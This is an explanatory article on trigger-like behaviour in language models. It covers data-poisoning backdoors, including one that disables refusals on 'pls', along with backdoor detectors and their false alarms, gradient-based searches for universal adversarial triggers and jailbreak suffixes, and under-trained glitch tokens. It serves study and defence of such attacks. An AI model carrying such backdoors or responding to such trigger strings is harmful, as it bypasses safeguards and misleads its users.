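# Trigger-like behaviour in language models that nobody backdoored

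## Backdoors, clean models and false alarms

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Many researchers use "trojan" to mean the same thing. An organisation that buys or downloads a model rarely sees how its maker trained it, so researchers have built detectors that estimate whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

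A clean model is one whose makers trained it without deliberately poisoned data or tampered weights. Clean models also contain words, tokens and short strings that reliably change their behaviour. These natural triggers work like planted ones, but no attacker or experimenter put them there. They are a recurring problem for these detectors, because a detector that finds a natural trigger may flag a clean model as backdoored.

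### Tokens and vocabularies

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several tokens. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, the tokenizer of the model Llama 2 cuts "don't" into three tokens. It cuts "CalatheaOrnata", a houseplant's name that the organisers of a competition used as a trigger, into seven: Cal, at, he, a, Or, n, ata.

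Developers normally fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so some entries may appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn what to do with them. There are also too many possible strings to test them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows about 33 trillion strings of three tokens, and some 3.4 × 10³¹ strings as long as "CalatheaOrnata". It would be surprising if none of them had an odd effect on a given model, which is a reason to expect natural triggers even before looking at the evidence.

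### Planting a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning attacks as adversarial attacks during the training stage and lists backdoor poisoning as one category.

Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on 10,000 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". An attacker adds 100 negative reviews to the training set, each with the word "marzipan" inserted and its label changed to "positive". Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the labels, and "marzipan" predicts "positive" almost perfectly, so the classifier learns to associate the two. It still classifies ordinary reviews correctly, but it labels even a scathing review "positive" if the review contains "marzipan".

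The numbers in this example are realistic. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), poisoning 100 samples, or 1% of the training data, made the best trigger succeed about 95% of the time without reducing accuracy on clean test data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, achieved a success rate above 90% with ten poisoned samples. In the harder clean-label setting, where the attacker may alter texts but must leave every label correct, their attack needed 1.5% of the training data. The trigger does not have to be a rare word either. *BFClass* (2021) compared trigger designs and tentatively favoured medium-frequency words at random positions. A detector therefore cannot rely on planted triggers looking strange.

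In a model that writes text, the planted behaviour can be much more complex than a wrong label. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains the token "pls". TrojAI's evaluators trained a model that answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product. In a February 2026 blog post, Microsoft describes this sort of backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A malware scanner would not detect it, because it inspects code.

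### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a trigger's strength is the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the target behaviour. For a classifier the definition needs one refinement, which *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) includes: the test set must leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. If *t* is the target label, *D* the set of test inputs whose true label is something else, *g* the operation that inserts the trigger and *f* the model, then

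$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : f(g(x)) = t\}|}{|D|}$$

In the example above, *D* contains only negative reviews. Positive reviews would inflate the figure, because the classifier labels most of them "positive" whether or not they contain "marzipan".

An attack success rate means little without a baseline. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) tested a sentiment classifier on negative sentences with trigger keywords added. The clean model labelled 4.2% of these sentences "positive", about what one would expect from a classifier with roughly 93% accuracy. After poisoning, the figure rose to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed between 91.5% and 93.1%. The keywords count as a trigger because of this increase over the clean model. A clean classifier that mistakes half of all negative reviews for positive ones would give almost any word an attack success rate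 of about 50%.

The formula for attack success rate does not take into account how the model acquired its behaviour. Anyone can compute it for a string in a clean model, and a natural trigger can score as high as a planted one.

### What a detector can get right and wrong

A detector either flags a model as backdoored or passes it. The model may or may not have a backdoor, so there are four possible outcomes.

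| | The model is backdoored | The model is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | Correct detection | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Detector passes it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass (true negative) |

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean models that the detector flags. It uses only the right-hand column, so it does not measure how many of the flags are wrong, which also depends on how common backdoors are. If half of 1,000 models were backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and has a 5% false alarm rate would raise 450 correct flags and 25 false ones. If only ten were backdoored, it would raise nine correct flags and about 50 false ones, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. TrojAI's test collections were about half backdoored. Nobody knows the proportion among models in public circulation, but it is presumably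 far lower, so a false alarm rate that looks tolerable in a competition could make a scanner useless in practice.

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model is flagged. Evaluators often avoid this choice by reporting the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). TrojAI switched to ROC-AUC after finding that early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave badly calibrated probabilities. ROC-AUC is a fair summary of how well a detector separates the two groups, but it can't replace a false alarm rate at a threshold someone would use.

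### Two families of detector

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. The analyst reduces each layer to a few features, such as the mean, norm or singular values of its weight matrix, and trains an ordinary classifier on these features from many models already known to be clean or backdoored. Sometimes a simpler test is enough, because a backdoor that pushes every kind of input into one class forces the final layer to map a far wider range of features to that class than to the others. This tends to make the sum of the weights in that class's row unusually large. A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego used a standard outlier test to look for such a row. Weight analysis is fast, but it only produces a score for how odd the weights look and doesn't give the analyst a trigger to test. It also needs reference models similar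 to the one being examined, because the weights of clean models vary with architecture and training data. Reese and colleagues found that it is much less effective on large, complex models.

Trigger inversion starts from an output that an attacker might want and searches for a pattern that forces this output on many inputs at once. A suspiciously short and strong pattern counts as evidence of a backdoor. The search usually follows gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. This is fairly direct with images but harder with text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens and the search has to jump from one to another. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it needs much more computation. Unlike weight analysis, it produces a candidate trigger that anyone can test. But the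 search accepts any pattern that forces the output, so it can also find natural triggers.

### Natural triggers and their names

Some natural triggers are universal adversarial triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards one output on almost any input. They are found by an optimisation procedure much like trigger inversion. Others are under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and that the model handles erratically. Ordinary words and symbols can also have effects much larger than their meaning would explain. The likely explanation is often a spurious feature, a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. A standard example, which Reese and colleagues also use, is an image model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

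These kinds overlap. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched downloaded models for triggers and found a sentiment classifier in which the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of test reviews from positive to negative. The search had turned up an ordinary word with about the attack success rate that *BFClass* gives as typical of a successful planted backdoor. Another trigger they found, "compelling refreshing refreshing", turned negative reviews positive. This case is less clear-cut because both words are praise, and a sentiment classifier should give them some weight, though hardly enough to outweigh the rest of the review.

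The terminology is unsettled. Tao and colleagues call their finds "natural backdoors". "Natural trojan" is also common and appears in the executive summary of the TrojAI report. The evaluators who studied false positives in TrojAI's image and text classifiers chose "natural vulnerability" instead, because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model, while brittleness or a spurious feature does not. Some researchers also use "natural trigger" for a planted phrase that fits grammatically into the surrounding text, which is nearly the opposite of the sense defined above.

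### A working trigger does not prove an attack

A detector that finds a working trigger has not shown that anyone planted it. Hughes and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, where a string with a high attack success rate is evidence that the behaviour can be elicited. Reese and colleagues describe the same problem with images. A small patch that makes a model misclassify any image carrying it may be a planted trigger, or it may be an adversarial example, an input that someone optimised against a finished model that nobody had poisoned. The two behave very similarly, and the form of the patch does not distinguish them either, because researchers have used adversarial patterns as planted triggers. A model that learned one class badly can also cause confusion.

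How much this matters depends on what the user of the detector wants to know. Tao and colleagues hold that natural backdoors are as dangerous as injected ones, since an attacker can exploit either. On that view, a scanner is right to flag the "tomatoes" classifier. For a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, the same flag is a false alarm and could lead to an unjust accusation. The false alarm rate in its usual sense is relevant to this buyer because it is based on how the models were trained.

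The measurement therefore requires models with a known history, and evaluators can be certain a model is clean only if they trained it themselves. TrojAI's evaluators produced 19,264 models for this purpose. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean control for each of their configurations in exactly the same way as the backdoored model, but without the poisoned examples. Tao and colleagues scanned models from the internet, some of them from the official site of the software library PyTorch. These models are very probably clean, but this depends on trusting the people who published them.

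Evaluators who train a model themselves still can't be sure it is clean if they start from someone else's model. TrojAI's large language models and the controls of Hughes and colleagues all began as publicly released models, which the evaluators then trained further. These models still carry the effects of whatever was in the original developers' data, and Reese and colleagues concede that modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every sample. For such models, "clean" means only that the evaluators added no poison.

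## Universal adversarial triggers in text classifiers and GPT-2

Much of what researchers know about natural triggers goes back to a search procedure that Wallace, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). Most earlier attacks on language models altered one input at a time, so an attacker needed a new alteration for every review or question. An attacker has to find a universal trigger only once and can then share it with people who have no access to the model. Wallace and colleagues ran their search on models trained in the ordinary way on standard datasets, so the triggers they found were all natural.

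### How the search works

Suppose the attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews "negative". The search looks for the trigger that makes this label most likely on average:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

Here *t* is a review from the dataset 𝒯, *t*<sub>adv</sub> is the trigger, the semicolon joins the two, *f* is the model and *ỹ* is the target label. The loss ℒ is small when the model gives the target label a high probability. The expectation makes the trigger universal, because a string that works on only one review barely lowers the average loss.

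Nobody can try every three-token string, so the search improves a dummy trigger step by step:

1. Start with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Run the model and compute how the loss would change if the embedding of each trigger token moved slightly. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Average these gradients over the batch.
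3. For one position in the trigger, use the averaged gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it took that position.
4. Run the model with the most promising candidates, keep the best trigger or triggers by their real loss, and move to the next position.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line around the current token. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of the current token at position *i* and *e′* that of a possible replacement, the search wants

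$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; (e' - e_i)^\top \, \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

where 𝒱 contains the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. The expression multiplies the distance the embedding would move by the slope of the loss in that direction. A large negative result promises a large drop in loss.

In a small invented example of one replacement, embeddings have only two numbers, and the current token "the" is at (0.2, 0.1). The batch contains two positive reviews, with gradients of (1.0, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.2), so the average gradient is (0.8, −0.4). The current loss is 2.30, which corresponds to a 10% probability of "negative". The candidate "carpet", at (−0.5, 0.6), differs from "the" by (−0.7, 0.5), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.7 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −0.76.

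| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | (−0.5, 0.6) | (−0.7, 0.5) | −0.76 | 1.90 |
| Tuesday | (−0.3, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.8) | −0.72 | 1.39 |
| window | (0.1, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.20 | not run |
| violin | (0.9, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.4) | +0.72 | not run |

The estimate slightly favours "carpet", but it is a straight-line approximation that is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. When the search runs the model with the two best candidates, "Tuesday" lowers the loss more, to 1.39, which corresponds to a 25% probability of "negative". The trigger becomes "Tuesday the the", and the search moves to the second position.

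The approximation makes it possible to score the whole vocabulary with one small multiplication per token, which Wallace and colleagues found took less computation than a single run of any model they studied. They then ran the model on only 20 candidates per position for sentiment and 100 for GPT-2. Beam search keeps several of the best partial triggers at each position, in case a second-best word combines better with what comes next. This made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably in reading comprehension, where they kept five partial triggers.

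Wallace and colleagues also restarted the search from random triggers and reached a similar loss each time, which they take to mean that a model has several effective triggers. A detector that inverts triggers with this kind of search could therefore find one of these natural triggers, even if the model also contains a planted one.

### Sentiment: strange words and obvious ones

Wallace and colleagues first tried the search on a sentiment classifier for film reviews. They excluded words on a standard list of sentiment words, since the search might otherwise return "amazing". The search found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with one word lowering accuracy on positive reviews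 to 46% and ten words lowering it to 13%.

The filter greatly affects how such results should be read. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the experiment on the same film reviews without the filter. The search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. A much cruder method, which drew words at random and kept those that raised the loss most, found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11%. Even "bad bad bad", which needs no search, cut it to 38%. These are borderline cases, like "compelling refreshing refreshing", which Tao and colleagues found. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is much odder, because the meaning of the words doesn't explain the effect.

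Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by repeatedly generating triggers and adding them to the training data. This raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, still far below the classifier's roughly 90% accuracy on unmodified reviews.

### Natural language inference and the bias in SNLI

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "A man plays the guitar on a stage", then "A man is making music" is an entailment. Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and searched for single-word triggers to put in front of the hypothesis. They searched on two models at once by averaging the models' gradients. They kept a third model, which used a different kind of word embedding, out of the search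 to test whether the triggers transfer.

Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94%, the mean of the three models, to 0.55% in the headline result. The 0.55% figure does not appear in the detailed results, but these show even lower accuracy for the most effective word, "nobody". With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, the two attacked models classified 0.03% and 0.15% of entailment pairs correctly, and the third model 0.50%. One of the attacked models labelled 99.43% of the pairs "contradiction". "Sad", "scared" and "championship" worked nearly as well but pushed the answers to "neutral".

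Triggers had less effect on the other two classes. On average, they cut accuracy by 64 to 81 points on neutral pairs, depending on the model, but by only 8 to 19 points on contradiction pairs. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because such models also tend to predict "entailment" when premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger is the same for every premise, so it can't create this overlap.

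Earlier studies had already found that single words in SNLI's hypotheses correlate with the labels. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\, p(c)}$$

The fraction compares how often the word *w* and the label *c* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose there are 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 30 of them, 27 of which are contradictions. If the word and label were unrelated, we would expect 10 contradictions among those 30. The ratio is therefore 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 1. Wallace and colleagues added a constant to the counts so that a word that occurs only twice, both times in the same class, does not top the ranking.

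Wallace et al. ranked all words in SNLI by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label and checked where the triggers fell. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. All ten of the triggers listed for contradiction were in the top 5%, as were eight of the ten for neutral but only five of the ten for entailment. The triggers therefore match the data most closely where they work best, which supports the explanation that they exploit patterns in the dataset.

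Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, without any search, by putting words with a very high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. "No" brought one model's accuracy down to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. This is better evidence than the ranking alone, because counting words in the training data was enough to predict working triggers. They did not retrain a model on data with the correlation removed, which would have been the most direct test of the cause.

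The triggers "nobody" and "no" are negations that can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so the model may be partly right to change its prediction, although a hypothesis that begins "nobody A man is making music" is hardly a proper sentence. Negation does not explain "tv" or "championship". The concern applies more strongly to fact checking. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) used the same kind of search on a classifier that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and eight of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". Adding "nothing" to a claim may make it false, and the search found weaker triggers when it also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

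### Reading comprehension on SQuAD

SQuAD is a set of questions about paragraphs of text, which models answer by marking a passage in the paragraph. An attacker who wants a particular answer therefore has to put it into the text. Wallace and colleagues chose one answer for each type of question: a violent four-word phrase for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". They then searched for words to put around each answer and placed the whole string in front of the paragraph. They counted a success only if the model marked exactly the planted answer.

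They ran the search on a simple model called BiDAF, then tried the triggers on three others: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently, one with ELMo embeddings and one with characters. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the rate for the bare answer, without the optimised words, in brackets.

| Question type | BiDAF (searched) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
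|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 (0.6) | 14.2 (3.2) | 49.7 (12.9) | 20.6 (0.0) |
| Who | 48.3 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.5) | 4.2 (1.0) | 15.4 (10.4) |
| When | 44.0 (28.6) | 20.8 (19.2) | 31.4 (26.5) | 18.0 (7.7) |
| Where | 46.7 (16.9) | 9.4 (5.4) | 5.9 (0.6) | 9.4 (0.2) |

The optimised words add between 15 and 35 points on BiDAF, but often much less on the other models. The "when" trigger fools QANet on 20.8% of questions, while the bare date fools it on 19.2%. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the triggers transfer, though imperfectly because they overfit to BiDAF. On these figures, the triggers do transfer for "why" questions, but inconsistently for the rest.

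The paper's best-known result, that a trigger made a model give the violent answer to 72% of "why" questions, comes from the ELMo version of the model. On the model originally attacked, the success rate was 31.6%. Wallace and colleagues removed words from that trigger one at a time while querying the ELMo version, and kept the most effective remainder, which succeeded on 72.9% of "why" questions. Because they used the ELMo version's answers but not its gradients, the result is a mixture of transfer and a fresh attack. The test set had only 155 "why" questions.

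Dataset bias explains much less here than in SNLI. Some trigger words correlate with the question type. For example, "because" has the highest PMI of all words just before the answer to a "why" question. Other trigger words don't, such as "how", which never occurs within four tokens before the answer to a "who" question. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words alone, the best of 20 random attempts did only slightly better than the bare answer, and for "why" questions it failed completely on all four models. Word order also matters, since shuffling the words around the answer reduced the "why" trigger's average success from 31.6% to 1.7%.

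The triggers seem to exploit the way the models match answers to question types. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions. With only that word to go on, the model selects a passage that resembles an answer of the right type, and the trigger supplies one. The specific answer hardly matters, since the success rate stayed above 40% when "jeff dean" or "los angeles" replaced the original names.

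### Text generation with GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues whatever text it receives. It has no label for an attack to target, and no single continuation would fit every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger that raises the probability of a set of about thirty short racist statements they had written. They used a six-token trigger and the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

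The search returned a nonsensical string that includes the name of an ethnic group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations from the trigger alone and labelled them by hand. They judged 63 to be explicitly racist and all but two to be offensive or at least about race. (Their four exclusive categories add up to 110, so one of the figures is presumably a misprint.) With only the group's name as input, 2 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist, so the name alone doesn't explain the effect. Replacing it in the trigger with the name of another group still produced racist text.

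The same string worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, where 58 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) later tried it unchanged on OPT-350M, a language model from Meta, and again got racist and offensive text. Because the string works on models from two companies, its effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The models may have learned the same associations from similar web text, but neither study tests this.

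### Triggers with and without a visible cause

The triggers differ in how easily they can be explained. The SNLI words are the easiest. "Nobody" is a spurious feature that anyone with the training data can confirm by counting, and the count also predicts triggers that the search never returned. The film-review trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" is also easy to explain, though its words are a legitimate reason for the label. The SQuAD triggers exploit a habit of the model that its designers can recognise, although word counts alone would not have produced them. "Zoning tapping fiennes" and the GPT-2 string are the hardest to explain. Wallace and colleagues call the GPT-2 triggers nonsensical and offer no link to the data.

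A trigger with no visible link to the training data may still have one. Film reviews have labels, so one could check whether "fiennes" occurs more often in negative ones. This is much harder for GPT-2, because its training text has no labels and OpenAI did not publish it. An investigator who finds such a string in a downloaded model therefore can't explain it by pointing to a correlation in the training data. Competitors have also submitted strings of this sort in place of planted triggers.

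### Newer language models

The 2019 models were small, and most did only one task. Later work found the same weakness in larger ones. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* reports that a five-token trigger cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compact pretrained model, on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) studied small general-purpose language models that choose between label words instead of being trained for one task. Suffixes of four to ten tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B on ordinary tasks and carried over to other tasks and model families.

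The triggered behaviour need not be an error. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looked for a suffix that makes small instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models answer in German, whatever the user asks. Akar first worked out how the model's internal activity differs between German and English text, then searched for a suffix that shifts the activity in the same direction, rather than one that produces particular German words. The suffix reproduced the effect almost perfectly and transferred well to some sibling models, but barely to a larger Gemma model. Someone who found such a string while scanning a downloaded model would have some reason to suspect a backdoor, even though the string only triggers the model's ordinary ability to write German.

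Researchers have also adapted gradient search to find strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Early results suggested that such strings transfer from one model to almost any other. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models. It measured the increase in harmful answers over the same requests without the string, a baseline that attack success rates leave out.

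Strings found on some models worked on a few others, but the average increase in harmful answers was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. All three had been through preference optimisation, a form of safety training that uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings did not even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers were much easier to attack, though this was hard to see from their normal behaviour. Without an added string, one of them gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, compared with 1.0% for Starling, but a search soon found strings that made it give harmful answers.

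Meade and colleagues do not rule out transferable strings for the safety-trained models. They used one search method and stopped it after 24 hours, when it had still found nothing for some models. They reproduced part of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. All these models are now old, and the paper's result is best read as a warning against assuming that triggers transfer.

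Shared ancestry does not reliably predict transfer either. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested strings across three chat models of the Mistral family. Strings found on Hermes-2 worked on Zephyr and NeuralChat 58% and 75% of the time, while strings found on those two worked on Hermes-2 11% and 13% of the time. The three share a base, so the difference presumably comes from instruction tuning, which can make a model harder to attack without stopping strings found on it from working on others.

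The most recent evidence comes from Jev, a commercial model made by TypeSafe that reads a document and a developer's question and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) could not use gradients because they had no access to Jev's weights. They made small random edits to a suffix, queried Jev on ten documents and kept the edits that most increased the average probability of the wrong answer. They excluded words related to the subject of the question so that the right answer would stay the same.

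They did this for nine datasets, most of which involve classifying a document's topic, for example whether a news text is about sports. On documents not used in the search, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 correct and confident answers (43%). A neutral note of the same kind flipped none, and neither did direct instructions to give the wrong answer, so Jev was not simply obeying the text. Most of the suffixes were garbled questions about whether the negative answer is accurate, and deleting or reordering their words removed nearly all of the effect.

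Because the developer's question defines the task, one Jev suffix can affect many applications. Liu and colleagues tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, where it flipped 18% of the answers on average. The suffix found on full scientific papers flipped 90% to 100% on five other datasets, including a set of news texts. Searching the news texts directly had produced a suffix that flipped only 10% of the answers there. That search missed a far stronger trigger, which is a good reason not to treat a failed or weak search as evidence that a model has no natural triggers.

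## Under-trained tokens, from SolidGoldMagikarp to current vocabularies

Most universal adversarial triggers combine several tokens that a model handles normally on their own, but a model often mishandles a single under-trained token wherever it occurs. Under-trained tokens are also easier to find, because even a large vocabulary has only a few hundred thousand entries and a researcher can test every one.

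### How Rumbelow and Watkins found them

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the effect by accident while developing a method for generating prompts. They grouped the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters of similar embeddings, then looked up the token closest to a cluster's centre to see what the cluster had in common. The same odd strings kept coming up, whatever the cluster was about, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.) When they asked ChatGPT about these strings, it could not repeat them. It reliably returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

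Rumbelow and Watkins then tried twelve wordings of the request on an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Some answers were evasive, such as "I can't hear you". In others, the model substituted a different word ("DevOnline" became "dog") or spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter. It answered "You're a jerk" when the string was "StreamerBot". The same request could also produce different answers at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time. They guess that an unfamiliar token leaves several continuations almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determine which one the model picks.

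To count these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand, and ChatGPT then repeated all but 374 of those. They judged 133 of the 374 "truly weird". The other 241 were often word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

A second post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), compared how three models with public weights repeated the odd tokens and other strings. Each prompt gave three examples of correct repetition and then the string to repeat.

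| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more useful baseline because they show that an unfamiliar string is not enough to cause the failure. This is probably because the tokenizer splits a nonsense string into short tokens that appeared often in training, but encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

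### Where the strings came from

Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, the version of the first post on the LessWrong forum, traced several of the names to r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" come from the usernames of two of its most active members. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, from June 2023, reports that another member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, and that GPT-4 misread the token " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

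Other tokens seem to come from online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline") or computer games. One commenter had written the program that another token, "TPPStreamerBot", is named after, which copied a game streamer's chat messages to Reddit. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* later searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and reported a source for every token that earlier investigations had left unidentified, except two that consist mostly of question marks.

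Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokenizer and the models were trained on different texts. OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web pages but curated the models' training text more heavily. Commenters plausibly suggested that a filter for low-quality text would remove thousands of comments containing only a number, along with the usernames.

### Why a vocabulary holds tokens that the model never learned

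The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges the pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Tokens from earlier merges stay in the vocabulary even if a longer token built from them has made them almost useless.

Suppose the sample contains only three words: "the" 900 times, the username "zorbfan" 500 times and "cat" 300 times. The vocabulary has room for ten merges. The first two produce "th" and "the". The next six produce "zo", "zor", "zorb", "zorbf", "zorbfa" and "zorbfan", and the last two produce "ca" and "cat". The developers then collect a much larger text to train the model and drop the forum thread that contained the username.

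| Token | Occurrences in the tokenizer's sample | Occurrences in the model's training text |
|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 60,000,000 |
| cat | 300 | 40,000 |
| zorb | 500, all inside the username | 12 |
| zorbfan | 500 | 0 |

Training text changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in it, so it never changes the embedding of "zorbfan", which does not appear there. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If it shrinks the embedding by 0.1% per step, an embedding of length 1 has a length of 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007, after 5,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its random starting value. In both cases, typing "zorbfan" gives the rest of the network a vector that training did not prepare it for.

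On the output side, the model predicts the next token by comparing its internal state with an output embedding for each vocabulary entry. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others. Since "zorbfan" never comes next, its score only goes down. This is why a model may be unable to produce such a token even when the prompt contains it.

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings for input and output, which are called tied embeddings. If a token never occurs in training, only its use as an output shapes its embedding, so the embedding does not shrink towards zero. Under-trained tokens are harder to detect because they do not look alike in every model. Rumbelow and Watkins found that the odd tokens lay closest to the average embedding in GPT-2 small and GPT-J but farthest from it in GPT-2 XL.

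### Land and Bartolo's three-step test

Asking a model to repeat each token is slow for large vocabularies, and someone has to sort the failures by hand. Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the process in *Fishing for Magikarp* by using the model's weights to find the tokens most likely to be under-trained, then querying the model only about those.

1. **Check the tokenizer.** Turn each token into text and run that text through the tokenizer again. If the result is a different token, no ordinary input can ever produce the original one, and the test sets it aside as unreachable. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because these cannot go into a prompt as text.
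2. **Rank the rest by their embeddings.** If the input embeddings are separate, the length of the input embedding is the indicator, and a short one is suspicious. If the embeddings are tied, compare each token's output embedding with those of tokens that are certainly untrained, such as entries that the developers reserved for later use.
3. **Ask the model.** Take the most suspicious 2% and put each token into three prompts that make repetition almost inevitable. One contains a long series of identical inputs and outputs, another asks what the token means after showing how to answer, and the third simply repeats the token several times. The test confirms a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more in any of the prompts.

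For tied embeddings, step 2 averages the output embeddings of the known untrained tokens into a reference vector *u*<sub>ref</sub> and computes the cosine distance of each token *i* from it:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|E_i\| \, \|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

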